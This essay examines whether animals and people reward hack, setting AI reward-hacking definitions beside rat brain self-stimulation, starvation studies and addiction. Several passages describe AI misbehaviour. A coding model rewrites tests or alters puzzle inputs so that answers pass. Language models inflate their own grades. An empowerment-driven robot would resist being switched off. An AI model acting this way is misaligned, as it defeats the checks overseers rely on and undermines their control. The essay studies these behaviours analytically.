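# Do living brains reward hack? Self-stimulation and addiction as tests of the claim that embodiment prevents it

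## What counts as reward hacking in a machine and in an animal

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high reward while defeating the reward's purpose. The term comes from artificial intelligence, where engineers train many systems by reinforcement learning. The system tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and shifts towards the actions that bring higher rewards. In one well-known case, a program in a boat-racing game steered in circles to collect bonus items instead of following the course.

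Some writers hold that machines reward hack because they have no body to keep alive and no motivation of their own. Animals have both, yet some laboratory rats have starved while pressing a lever that sent current into their brains, and people die of drugs they took for the effect on their brains. If reward hacking is a defect of machines without bodies, this behavior must either have a different cause or not count as reward hacking. Whether it counts depends on the definition, which computer scientists wrote with machines in mind.

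### Rewards, policies and proxies

A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. Its return is the sum of the rewards the agent collects over time by following it, usually with later rewards counting for less. The reward often stands in for something harder to measure. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) opens with the case of Hanoi in 1902, where French officials afraid of plague paid a bounty for each dead rat and later for each tail. Residents delivered thousands of tails, but tailless rats began to appear in the city, and some people bred rats for the money. The officials wanted fewer rats, and the tails were a proxy, a measurable stand-in for that goal.

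In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues defined reward hacking mathematically. They compare a true reward with a proxy across a set of policies, and call the proxy hackable if some change of policy raises its expected return but lowers the expected true return. Their example is a robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, whose owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, even though the owner prefers two clean rooms to one. A proxy that rewards the attic and bedroom but ignores the kitchen is not hackable if the robot can only clean a room or leave it, because no plan that scores higher on this proxy leaves fewer rooms clean.

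The second proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. A policy that always cleans only the attic scores 1 on the proxy, while one that always cleans the kitchen and flips a coin to decide whether to clean the attic too averages 0.5. Yet the first policy cleans one room and the second cleans one and a half on average. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all randomized policies, every proxy is hackable except in two uninteresting cases, when it ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does or when one of the two rewards is constant.

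So nearly every proxy is hackable, and calling one hackable is a weak criticism. As *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, the existence of such a pair of policies leaves open whether the policy an agent learns does harm. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a test closer to ordinary usage, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. It starts from a reference policy, a normal way of behaving under which proxy and true reward tend to rise and fall together. Reward hacking occurs when the policy that scores best on the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. This test carries over to animals fairly well. The reference could be the life of a rat that forages, sleeps and mates, and the test is then whether a rat that does everything it can to get the reward ends up worse off than that.

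Whether behavior counts as reward hacking then depends heavily on the reference it is compared with. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth) gives an example in which true utility is the sum of two goods, say happiness and beauty, resources are limited, and the agent maximizes happiness alone. The agent ends up with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. This is a loss if it began with 3 units of each, since its total utility falls from 6 to 4.25, but a small gain if it began with 2 of each. By the same reasoning, whether a caged rat that presses a lever for a drug is reward hacking depends partly on what else is available in the cage.

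### Exploiting a proxy and tampering with the reward

Saccharin tastes sweet but provides no nutrition. John and colleagues' catalogue includes sweetness as a proxy for nutrition, and it is a good one in a world of fruit and honey. An animal that drinks saccharin solution still acts on the world in the usual way, by finding something and swallowing it, but the taste no longer comes with food. An electrode in the brain instead directly supplies the signal that food would otherwise have to produce.

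In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designer has in mind, from the observed reward, the number the machine receives. Reward tampering is improper influence on the process that produces the observed reward. A machine can tamper by altering the reward function or by corrupting the information the function receives. The term does not cover gaming a badly written reward function. Everitt and colleagues list rats with electrodes as a real case of tampering and add that pleasure-giving drugs fit the same description.

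Coding models can reward hack by both routes. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a test environment built around an arithmetic puzzle, the proxy reward is 1 if a test program returns "True", while the true reward requires a correct solution. A model can change the puzzle's numbers so that a trivial answer fits them, which corrupts the information the test receives. It can also rewrite the test so that every answer passes, which alters the reward function.

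In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) prove that if an agent can always get the maximum reward of 1 by tampering, and honest work always brings less, then tampering is the better choice at every step, however much the agent discounts the future. They also trained two small language models to answer questions and grade their own answers. When the grade served as the reward, one model's reward on a summarizing task rose to about 0.95 while the quality score of its summaries stayed near 0.05. With outside grading, the quality score was about 0.20.

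That proof doesn't refer to bodies, but it assumes an agent that maximizes its reward signal and can always tamper with it. Neither assumption is obviously true of a rat. A rat has no electrode until a researcher implants one. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* also notes that the reward function that shapes a policy need not be the goal the policy ends up pursuing, so training an agent by reward doesn't guarantee that it will want reward.

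Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking. They call the distinction between tampering and exploitation somewhat imprecise, since a reward function could in principle rule out every kind of tampering if it were defined over a model of the world that included tampering's effects. Saccharin is a slightly awkward case. It activates the tongue's sweetness receptors without sugar, so one could describe it as false input to a sensor. It counts as proxy exploitation below because the animal's reward channel is working normally on something the animal ate. Electrodes and drugs that act directly on the brain's reward circuits count as tampering.

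Reward tampering is nicknamed "wireheading" after the electrode experiments, but papers use the word in different ways. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* limits it to direct interference with the signal that enters the learning algorithm, and gives drugs that mimic dopamine as an example. *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2018) applies it to any pursuit of reward that conflicts with a system's long-term objectives, which includes addiction in general. This report uses it only for reward tampering.

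### The reward prediction error

All this presupposes that a brain has something like a reward signal to tamper with. The leading candidate is the reward prediction error, the difference between what an animal gets, or newly expects to get, and what it had predicted. In the standard notation:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(\text{next state}) - V(\text{state})$$

Here *r* is the reward that arrives on this step. *V* is the value of a state, the learner's current estimate of all the reward still to come from it. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. After each step the learner adds a fraction of δ to its value for the state it has just left.

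A rat sees a light and then receives a food pellet worth 1, and each time it corrects its estimate of the light's value by half the error. The value starts at 0, so when the first pellet comes, the error is δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the value rises to 0.5. On the next trial δ is 0.5, and the value rises to 0.75. After many trials the value is close to 1 and the pellet produces almost no error. If the rat cannot tell when the light will come on, the moment before it has a value of about 0, so with γ at 0.9 the light now produces an error of δ = 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. If the light comes on and the pellet then fails to arrive, δ = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

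Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, matched this pattern to recordings from dopamine neurons in monkeys. These neurons release dopamine, a chemical messenger, from the midbrain to regions involved in motivation and action. A monkey learned to touch a lever when a small light came on, and received fruit juice for doing so. Before training, most of the dopamine neurons fired a short burst after the juice. After several days of training, they fired at the light instead. When the juice failed to come, their firing dropped below its normal rate at the moment the juice was due. Schultz and colleagues proposed that these neurons broadcast δ, both to correct the brain's predictions and to influence its choices.

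The dopamine neurons gave the same kind of burst for a morsel of apple as for a drop of juice, as expected of a signal for how good an event of any kind is. If the burst works as δ, the signal is open to tampering, because anything that causes the burst will strengthen the behaviour that came before it, whether or not food arrived. David Redish's model of addiction starts from this point: a drug adds an error that learning can never cancel.

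Researchers dispute whether dopamine carries exactly this quantity. In *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) call the resemblance probably one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience, but they also review dopamine neurons that do not show it and experiments in which dopamine supports learning without any reward. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) taught thirsty mice that a tone announces sugar water. Mice with one minute between trials needed 94 trials on average, and mice with ten minutes between trials needed about 9, so both groups learned in about the same total time. Standard prediction-error models treat the speed of learning as a free parameter and do not predict this pattern. Burke and colleagues favour a model in which a reward triggers learning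 about which cues came before it.

The debate continues. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* supports the older account, and *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* supports the newer one. The outcome may not matter much for reward hacking. On either account dopamine governs what the animal learns, so a chemical or an electric current that changes dopamine can also change the learning.

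### What the reward is for in an animal

We can at least ask a machine's designer what its reward was for, but nobody designed a rat's reward system, so we have to say what purpose it serves before we can judge whether a rat has defeated that purpose. John and colleagues do this by attributing goals. Biologists can explain a peahen's behaviour well by supposing that she aims to give her chicks the best chances, even though she may not represent any such aim. John and colleagues also argue that a proxy can fail without anyone intending or noticing it, so a rat need not know that it is reward hacking.

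Whether an animal counts as reward hacking depends on which goal one imputes to it. In their table of examples, the goal behind the brain's reward signal is "utility, fitness", while the goal behind a taste for sweet things is "nutrition, health", which is not the same. Neth can leave the choice of goal open because his argument works for moral, aesthetic or any other kind of value. To judge animals, we have to choose, and there are three possible standards.

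One standard is reproductive success. Animals with working reward systems left more descendants, which is why such systems exist. Another is the organism's health, meaning whether it is alive, fed and in working order. A third, for people, is their considered aims, meaning what they would endorse on reflection. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) touches on this third standard in an aside, which says that a human would probably enjoy an addictive drug while taking it but would not want to be an addict.

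Whether contraception counts as reward hacking depends on the standard used to judge it. If the standard is reproductive success, it is one of the clearest cases in biology, since sexual pleasure is a proxy for conception and the couple gets the pleasure while preventing conception. If the standard is health, contraception is mostly harmless and often beneficial, because pregnancy and childbirth carry risks. If the standard is the couple's considered aims, nothing has gone wrong, because they got what they planned.

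The results are different for heroin. Judged by health, using it is reward hacking because an overdose stops breathing, and it is the tampering kind because the drug acts on receptors that normally respond to the body's own chemical messengers. Judged by a person's considered aims, it is usually reward hacking too, since many users want to quit and find that they cannot, though someone who knew the risks and stood by the habit would be an exception. Judged by reproductive success, the result oddly depends on age, since a fatal overdose at twenty may prevent all the children a person would have had, while one at sixty, with the children grown, makes almost no difference.

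The standard used to judge behaviour can settle the question about embodiment before any evidence is considered. If the standard is reproductive success, so much of ordinary human life fails it that "living brains reward hack" becomes true almost by definition. Considered aims come closest to what most people find terrible about addiction, but researchers cannot ask a rat about its aims, and years of drug use may change a person's. Health can be observed in both rats and people. The embodiment account should also be strongest by this standard, since it holds that a vulnerable body gives its owner a stake in staying intact. But judged by health, a mountaineer who knowingly accepts the danger fails in the same way as an addict. No standard is right for every case, so later sections specify which one they use when they call a behaviour reward hacking.

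## The claim that a body or inner drives would prevent it

Kiefer's *On the possibility of deep alignment* (2025) gives the most direct version of the embodiment account. He argues that living things generate their own motivation, that programs on ordinary digital computers do not, and that we should expect reward hacking as one of the resulting faults. But he also cites the first experiment in which rats worked for brain stimulation, and the case of a patient who compulsively stimulated their own brain, so his claim must be narrower than that living brains never reward hack.

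### Entropy and the power to revise oneself

Entropy measures how evenly probability spreads over a set of possibilities. An animal certain to do one thing has zero entropy in its behaviour, and an animal equally likely to do any of ten things has the most that ten options allow. Kiefer holds that life maximizes entropy under constraints. The constraints are the structures of the body and brain, which make some states much likelier than others and play a role like that of reward. Physicists describe this kind of balance with a quantity called free energy:

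$$F = U - TS$$

Here *U* is the average energy, which is low when the system is in states that the constraints favour. *S* is the entropy, and the temperature *T* sets how much weight entropy gets. A system that minimizes *F* spends most of its time in favoured states but sometimes visits the others.

A toy calculation shows how much protection this gives. Suppose an animal has ten possible actions, all with equal energy. Minimizing *F* then gives each a probability of 10%. If *T* is 1 and one action, pressing a lever, has an energy 1 unit lower than the others, its probability rises to 23%. If its energy is 5 units lower, its probability rises to 94%. The animal still tries other actions, but when the energy difference is large enough, it presses the lever nearly all the time.

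A program could minimize *F* too, so Kiefer requires the physics of the system itself to do the minimizing. A digital chip suppresses the random fluctuations in its circuits so that a program gives the same result every time. He compares such a program to a sign made of flaming letters, whose message lies in a shape imposed from outside and could be lit just as well by another source. In a brain, he argues, fluctuations in the cells affect the beliefs and desires of the whole animal, and no separate layer of code shields it from them.

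Kiefer links his argument to reward hacking through what he calls controller hacking, which means changing the structures that determine what one pursues. A program might be clever enough to rewrite its own objective, but its only reasons for doing so would come from the objective it already has. A pure reinforcement learner that starts to hack its reward therefore has "no possible grounds" for doing anything else, and Kiefer expects the tendency to grow as such agents become more sophisticated. Living things often change their own controls. People shift their bodies' set points by changing their habits, researchers have produced lasting changes in innate fear responses, and meditators train their own attention. Kiefer concludes that entropy maximization explains curiosity and exploration and "precludes myopic reward hacking as a rule".

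"As a rule" could mean "always" or "normally", but only "normally" fits what he writes about people. He describes the evolved role of dopamine as, roughly, reinforcing behaviour that helps survival and well-being, and he accepts that drugs and electrodes can trigger the brain's pleasure centres directly. He thinks this makes perfect sense as short-sighted rationality, in which the agent manipulates its own body as part of its environment. But he calls it "pathological" in humans, whereas he sees a reinforcement learner that tampers with its own reward as working as designed.

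That distinction makes the argument harder to test, because anyone can dismiss a living counterexample as a pathology. It would help to know how common the pathology is, or how to recognize it other than by the reward hacking itself, but Kiefer's argument doesn't depend on either answer.

Kiefer does consider another objection, that people also revise themselves to serve goals they already have, as when someone starts meditating to feel calmer. He replies that the entropy term shows that motivation involves more than satisfying preferences. I think this establishes less than he needs. Entropy adds variation to an animal's behavior, but a rat that wanders away from a lever by chance has not found a reason to stop pressing it. Self-revision can also make things worse. Kiefer's examples of it include acquiring new drives by learning new preferences, which describes a growing craving just as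 well as a growing taste for exercise.

### Bodies that can break

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), including Kiefer and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, put less weight on the physics of computation and more on the risk of death. Their paper, *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, is mainly about how artificial agents might cope with new situations and care about others, but one of its arguments bears on reward hacking.

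They start from two facts about bodies. A body is vulnerable, because events in the world can damage the parts an agent uses to sense, decide and act. It is also mortal, because some damage leads to a terminal state, from which no action leads anywhere else. An agent that has to keep itself going under these conditions does well to keep its options open. The usual measure of options is empowerment, and Guckelsberger and Salge, in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, define it as follows:

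$$E = \max_{p(a)} I(S_{t+1}; A_t)$$

*I* is the mutual information between the agent's action now and what it senses next, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions, so empowerment measures what the agent could do rather than what it does. If four actions reliably lead to four outcomes that the agent can tell apart, empowerment is 2 bits. It is 0 if all four lead to the same outcome, and always 0 for a dead agent.

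Christov-Moore and colleagues add that some actions are harder to undo than others. Putting the lid back on a glass jar is easy, but restoring a smashed jar would take a great deal of time and energy. They expect an agent that has learned this from experience, and that maximizes its empowerment over a long period, to become cautious about drastic choices and resist gambles that offer a high reward but can't be undone. A fatal overdose can't be undone, so a mortal agent should have a strong reason to avoid risking one.

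But addiction rarely involves a single gamble. No one cigarette is irreversible, so a smoker who decides about each one separately may never face the choice that, according to the argument, they would refuse. The time period also matters. Christov-Moore and colleagues note that short-term empowerment generally leads to different actions from long-term empowerment. A rat can still walk to its food between two lever presses, so its empowerment over the next few seconds is intact, and the loss appears only over days. Nor can an agent learn from its own death. It has to learn caution from smaller losses or inherit it from ancestors that survived, and neither necessarily prepares it for a danger as new as a brain electrode.

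Researchers can test this version in simulation, which Kiefer's hardware requirement would rule out. Christov-Moore and colleagues hold that embodiment comes in degrees and that even an ordinary simulated learner has a little, because the rewards in its environment change its policy. A programmer can add more by making the agent's eyesight depend on its energy store or by letting its motors wear out. Christov-Moore and colleagues cite simulated agents that maximize the variety of their future actions and states. These agents head straight for food when their energy is low and behave more freely otherwise, even though they get no reward for surviving.

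Some in this camp think a body is not enough. Guckelsberger and Salge work within enactivism, the view that an organism makes sense of the world through its own activity in staying alive. Psychologists usually call a motivation intrinsic when someone does a thing for its own sake, and engineers use the word for an internal signal, such as novelty, that does not depend on a particular task. For enactivists, a motivation is intrinsic only if the agent's values arise from its own precarious existence, so a walking robot whose designer chose its goals does not qualify. Guckelsberger and Salge propose empowerment, an intrinsic motivation in the engineers' sense, as a way to meet the enactivist standard, but they concede that maximizing it doesn't make an agent's existence precarious.

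Their proposal also creates a risk that the robot would resist being switched off. A robot has zero empowerment once it is off, even with a full battery, so one that protected its empowerment would try to stay on. Christov-Moore and colleagues accept that giving machines a drive for self-preservation carries the same risk, but suggest that powerful agents with no stake in the world may be more dangerous.

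### Preferences in place of rewards

Active inference is a theory of brains and behaviour associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. In this theory, an agent has a model of what it expects to observe, including what it would like to observe, and acts to make its observations match that model. The surprise of an observation *o* is −log *P*(*o*), so observations that are less likely under the model are more surprising. An animal that expects a body temperature of 37 degrees finds 30 degrees very surprising and looks for warmth.

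Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, claim that this approach avoids the problem of badly specified rewards. The designer does not write a reward function, and any reward is just another observation that the agent may or may not prefer. They also distinguish maximizing a reward from matching a distribution, which could matter for addiction. Suppose an animal's preferences are 50% eating, 40% sleeping and 10% playing. A maximizer would try to spend all its time eating, whereas a matcher would divide its time in those proportions. If its preferences instead included 10% brain stimulation, a matcher would spend only a tenth of its time pressing the lever.

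But preferences can be badly specified too. Sajid and colleagues themselves say that a reward function can be read as the logarithm of a preference, or vice versa, so a badly chosen reward corresponds to a badly chosen preference. A cleaning robot that prefers to see no mess can satisfy that preference by switching off its camera, which is one of Kiefer's own examples of reward hacking. He also imagines a text predictor that seizes resources so that it receives only easily predicted inputs, and in a footnote he jokingly calls this "active inference".

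Defenders can partly answer this by pointing out that an active inference agent also values information, and a robot with its camera off learns nothing about the room. Whether the robot keeps its camera on depends on how strongly it values information compared with a clean view, and someone still has to get that balance right.

Sajid and colleagues also let agents learn their preferences from experience. They removed the reward from a version of FrozenLake, a simple game in which the player crosses a grid of ice without falling into holes. Their agent learned to prefer the outcomes it encountered and settled into a niche of its own. They remark that this niche might seem perverse in reinforcement learning terms, because it could minimize reward. The result weakens the hope that self-made preferences will be healthy, since an agent that comes to prefer whatever it often experiences could come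 to prefer a drug.

Friston, Ramstead and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly, in *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, that a living thing is defined by its many preferences, some precise, such as not being eaten, and some loose, such as coffee over tea in the morning. On this view, reinforcement learning, in its Bayesian form, is the special case in which one preference, for an outcome called reward, is very precise and all the others are vague. This may be the most appealing idea in the embodiment account, since a creature that must keep warm, fed, rested and safe seems badly suited to pursuing a single number. Yet the same description fits severe addiction, in which one preference has become so precise that the others hardly count. The theory fits both cases, so it gives no prediction about a brain until someone measures how precise its preferences are.

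### Values that come from staying alive

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) traces values to the way organisms keep themselves in existence. A cell constantly produces its own parts, a process biologists call autopoiesis, or self-production, and it dies if the process stops. On his account, value begins here, with what supports the process being good for the organism and what threatens it being bad. An AI system does not produce its own parts. If the power failed, it would stop without taking any steps to restore the supply. He concludes that it has acquired preferences but no inherent values. A robot body wouldn't change this, because it consists of hard, inert material and needs only a charged battery.

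Heylighen thinks people reward hack as well as machines. He blames imperfect proxies, and his examples include teachers who teach to the test and scientists who publish too many thin papers. He also describes the senses as proxies. When an animal spits out a bitter berry, taste is standing in for natural selection, which would otherwise remove the animals that ate poison. He grants that such proxies are "not immune" to loopholes, since a sweet fruit may be poisonous. But he claims that selection weeds out organisms that make such mistakes systematically, and that evolution has added many further checks that support one another.

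This is the best argument for expecting reward hacking to be rare in animals, and it suggests where to look for exceptions. Selection can remove a form of reward hacking only if it killed or sterilized enough animals over enough generations. Purified heroin and brain electrodes are much newer than poisonous fruit, so selection has had far less time to protect animals against them. Selection also acts on reproductive success, so we should expect it to give little protection from harm late in life.

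Other enactivists treat addiction as something their theory must explain. Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese (2019), in *The Enactive Approach to Habits*, describe a habit as a network of processes in the brain, the body and the surroundings that keeps itself going, somewhat as an organism does. This is a problem for enactivists, who derive value from self-maintenance, because it seems to make every habit good. Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese answer that a person's habits depend on one another, and that a bad habit is good for itself but seriously harms the person's well-being by crowding out other habits the situation calls for. *The Clinical Concept of Opioid Addiction Since 1877* also proposes an enactive approach to drug addiction. So enactivists can hold both that motivation comes from a living body and that the same kind of self-maintenance can sustain an addiction.

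Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, makes an argument that resembles the embodiment account. Drawing on the philosopher Martin Heidegger, he argues that an AI system lacks care, the concern for its own existence that comes with being mortal, and so cannot ask whether it should be optimizing at all. A manager who schedules her staff by algorithm may feel that something is wrong even while she does it correctly, and he thinks a machine has no such unease. He says this is not a causal alternative to the usual technical explanations, such as a badly specified objective. He also grants that people and institutions often chase metrics just as blindly, and that the difference between humans and machines is one "of possibility, not guaranteed actuality", so it would be unfair to count a rat that keeps pressing a lever to stimulate its brain, or a person who can't quit a drug, as evidence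 against him.

### Four claims that evidence can count against

These writers disagree with one another in places, and evidence against one may leave another untouched. Between them, and in the looser versions of the idea that people repeat, there are four claims that researchers can test:

1. Living agents do not reward hack.
2. Living agents reward hack only as an exception.
3. Living agents can stop for reasons of their own, and machines cannot.
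4. Bounded bodily needs remove the incentive to reward hack.

None of the writers above defends the claim that living agents never reward hack, but it is worth testing because the slogan "machines cheat because they have no body" suggests it. One clear case would refute it. If health is the standard, that case would be an animal with a working body that seriously harms itself to obtain a reward while food, water and rest are within reach.

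The claim that living agents reward hack only as an exception is closest to what Kiefer and Heylighen believe. Testing it requires knowing what proportion of the animals or people with easy access to a reward come to use it compulsively, meaning that they keep seeking it despite punishment or serious harm. The rarity of electrical self-stimulation in the general population is not evidence for the claim, because almost nobody has an electrode in their brain's reward circuits. The claim would be false if most healthy individuals became compulsive users even with good alternatives available.

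A low rate would support the claim but wouldn't show that the body is the cause. Price, law, friends and lack of opportunity also keep people away from drugs. Experimenters can separate these influences from the body's by changing an animal's surroundings but not its body. If the rate then swings from low to high, having a body can't be what keeps it low. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) argues similarly that we can't assume intelligence requires an embodied organism just because every existing intelligent agent is one.

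The claim about stopping is bolder about machines than about living agents, since it says only that living agents *can* stop. One person who gave up heroin with a supply at hand, because they wanted a different life, would be strong evidence for that. Stopping alone isn't enough, because a simple reward maximizer also stops pressing the lever when something else gives more reward or pressing starts to bring a penalty. Kiefer needs cases in which people change what they pursue, and recovery from addiction is the obvious place to look. The claim would be doubtful if people only ever stopped because the supply ran out or a larger reward or penalty came along.

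The claim about machines is that nothing could make them stop hacking their reward. Ten years ago, Amodei and colleagues warned that an agent that finds an easy way to hack its reward "won't be inclined to stop". A program that had found such a hack but did not use it, even though it gave more reward, would be evidence against the claim. Kiefer could reply that he was writing about a *pure* reinforcement learner and that this program was evidently something else. That reply would preserve his argument but limit it to fewer real systems.

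The claim about bodily needs rests on homeostatic reward, in which an agent earns reward by closing the gap between its needs and their set points. Food is worth much less to a full animal than to a hungry one, so an animal has no reason to collect it without limit. Kiefer sees some merit in this, and suggests that a "paperclip stabilizer" would be less threatening than a machine that makes as many paperclips as it can, and that objectives spread across many local processes may be slightly harder to hack. But he sets the idea aside as a digression, because an agent in a digital simulation still could not revise its most basic rules.

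A simpler reason for doubt is that a limit on reward removes the incentive to keep accumulating it, but the agent can still gain by taking the easiest route to the limit. In Africa and Ting's proof that tampering can beat honest work, the reward was already capped at 1. An agent with a bounded need for food can satisfy that need by eating or by interfering with its hunger signal. So the claim would fail if artificial agents with bounded needs learned to tamper with the signals that track those needs, or if well-fed, rested animals kept working for a drug or an electric current long after any natural need was met. The evidence for it would be much stronger if rats stopped seeking brain stimulation once they had had enough, as they do with food.

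## Rats that press a lever for electrical brain stimulation

James Olds discovered brain-stimulation reward at McGill University in Montreal. He had put a rat with a wire in its brain in an open arena, and he pressed a hand-held button to send in current for a quarter of a second at a time. He noticed that the rat kept returning to the area where it had received the last shock, according to the National Academy of Sciences' memoir *James Olds* (1999).

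In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954), Olds and Milner let rats stimulate their own brains by pressing a lever. For three hours each press sent a brief current into the rat's brain, and then for half an hour the lever did nothing. Olds and Milner divided the time into 30-second intervals and counted those in which the rat pressed at least once, according to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*. Rats with an electrode in the septal area, just above the hypothalamus, pressed in 75% to 92% of the intervals while the current was on and in 6% to 21% once it was off, according to SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*.

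The half hour without current was the control. The rat, the box and the lever stayed the same, so the current must have kept the rat pressing. But the score is crude, because a rat that presses twice a minute can score as high as one that presses sixty times. Olds and Milner also found sites where rats did everything they could to avoid the current, and many where it made no difference.

In *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, Olds (1958) reported that rats whose pedal delivered no current stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour, because it lay in front of the only opening in the box, and about five times an hour or less after that. When the pedal delivered current, the rate depended on where the electrode was. Rats pressed about 200 times an hour for current near the front of the forebrain, often around 5,000 times at the back of the hypothalamus, a small structure at the base of the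 brain that helps regulate hunger and thirst, and as many as 7,000 times in part of the midbrain. The rewarding area is large. When Olds placed 76 electrodes more or less at random in the midbrain and forebrain, rats sought the current at 36 of the sites and avoided it at 11.

A rat might press the lever quickly because the current sets off a repetitive movement, rather than because the rat is seeking the current. Olds tested this by making rats run through a maze to reach the pedal. On the first run of each day, a rat had received no current since the day before, so only its memory of the current could lead it to the pedal. These first runs took over 100 seconds on average on the first day, and about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the next three days. In another test, the rats had to cross a grid that shocked their feet. Well-fed rats endured far more painful shocks to get the current than rats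 that had gone 24 hours without food did to get food.

Olds also left some rats with the pedal for two days. One with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Rats with electrodes in the forebrain slowed down. One pressed 1,000 times in an hour when it had the pedal for an hour a day, but only 1,000 times in total when it had the pedal for 24 hours.

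### Which rats starved

Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, gave rats a short daily session in which they could press for either brain stimulation or food. The rats had no other chance to eat. Ten had electrodes aimed at the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres that runs through the hypothalamus, and others had electrodes in the septal area. All the septal rats kept their weight, and so did four of the ten with electrodes aimed at the bundle. The other six spent most of the session stimulating themselves and practically ignored the food. Their electrodes lay largely inside the bundle, while those of the four that ate lay further to the side. Routtenberg and Lindy described the six as self-starving and the four as surviving, which suggests that the six died or would have died if the sessions had continued.

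A year earlier, Valenstein and Beer had given rats continuous access to both food and stimulation, and those rats ate enough to keep their weight.

The difference in feeding time probably explains much of the contrast. Suppose a rat needs 15 grams of food a day and gets a 45-milligram pellet for each press. It must press about 333 times. If it has half an hour, that means one press every five and a half seconds, and any time at the other lever leaves it with less food. If it has all day, it can spend twenty hours on stimulation and still eat. A short feeding time is dangerous even without an electrode. In 1967 Routtenberg and Kuznesof gave ten rats food for one hour a day and a running wheel to live in. The rats ran more and more and steadily lost weight, and all ten had to leave the experiment within two weeks.

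Another possible explanation is that the current made the rats feel full. Spies, whose rats also preferred hypothalamic stimulation to food, suggested in 1965 that the stimulation triggered the mechanism that reduces hunger after a meal. Rossi and Stutz tested this idea on 16 rats in *The self-deprivation phenomenon* (1978). Each rat had half an hour a day to press a lever for water, and for four days it could also press for current at a lever on the opposite wall of a small box. After a recovery period, they gave each rat the same pattern of current it had earlier given itself, while only the water lever worked. They later repeated the procedure with food pellets.

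Eight of the rats almost completely neglected water when they could press for current, and the same eight neglected food. But the replayed current did not significantly reduce how much they pressed for either, so it had not taken away their hunger or thirst. Rossi and Stutz concluded that the rats preferred the current to food and water. Seven of the eight had electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle, and the other had one in the ventral tegmental area of the midbrain. None of the rats that kept eating had an electrode in the bundle. The eight had also pressed faster for current before any food or water was on offer, so the experiment can't separate the effect of electrode location from that of a stronger reward.

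In Routtenberg and Lindy's experiment, the rats that starved had electrodes in particular places and had to eat and stimulate themselves in the same short session. All the rats with electrodes in the septal area kept their weight. The popular story leaves out most of these details. In a teaching text from ENS Lyon, a French university, a rat with septal electrodes stimulates itself without stopping and no longer takes the time to eat. In other versions, the rat presses the lever until it dies.

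Rats do not always prefer stimulation to food. In *Brain Stimulation Reward Supports More Consistent and Accurate Rodent Decision-Making*, McMurray, Conway and Roitman (2017) offered rats a choice between sugar pellets and stimulation at various frequencies. The rats either clearly preferred the sugar or showed no preference.

### Measuring what the current is worth

Pressing speed is a poor measure of how much a rat values the current, since a drug can slow the rat's movements without making the reward less attractive. Rate-frequency curves give a better measure. The current comes in a train of short pulses, and the experimenter varies the number of pulses per second and records how fast the rat presses at each setting. The rat rarely presses at low frequencies. As the frequency increases, its pressing rate rises steeply over a narrow range and then levels off.

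Suppose a rat presses at half its top speed when it gets 50 pulses per second, and after an injection it does so at 40. The curve of pressing speed against pulse frequency has shifted left, which suggests that the same stimulation is now more rewarding. If the curve stays where it was but its top is lower, the rat has more likely become slower.

Pulses are a convenient unit because of how the brain seems to add them up. Shizgal's book chapter *On the neural computation of utility* describes evidence that, for a train of fixed length, the reward depends only on the total number of times the stimulated neurons fire. A hundred neurons firing ten times each produce the same reward as twenty firing fifty times each. A rat's willingness to work also depends on how much effort each reward requires, so Breton, Mullett and colleagues (2013) add that effort as a further dimension in *Validation and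 extension of the reward-mountain model*. This helps them identify the stage at which a drug or a period without food changes the rat's reward seeking.

Rats that control the current don't turn it up without limit. Stein and Ray (1959) gave rats two levers that delivered the same train of pulses, except that one also raised the current a little and the other lowered it. The two rats whose records they plotted switched levers now and then and kept the current within a fairly narrow range over sessions of four and six hours. Shizgal notes that at many sites the current also activates other neurons whose effects are unpleasant, so a rat could turn it down to avoid those effects rather than because it has had enough reward.

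In *On the neural computation of utility*, Shizgal and Conover (1996) compared brain stimulation with food, making the two rewards as alike as they could. Touching one spout gave a rat a train of electrical pulses in the lateral hypothalamus, and touching the other made a pump squirt sugar solution into its mouth. The solution drained out of the rat's stomach through a tube, so the rat never filled up.

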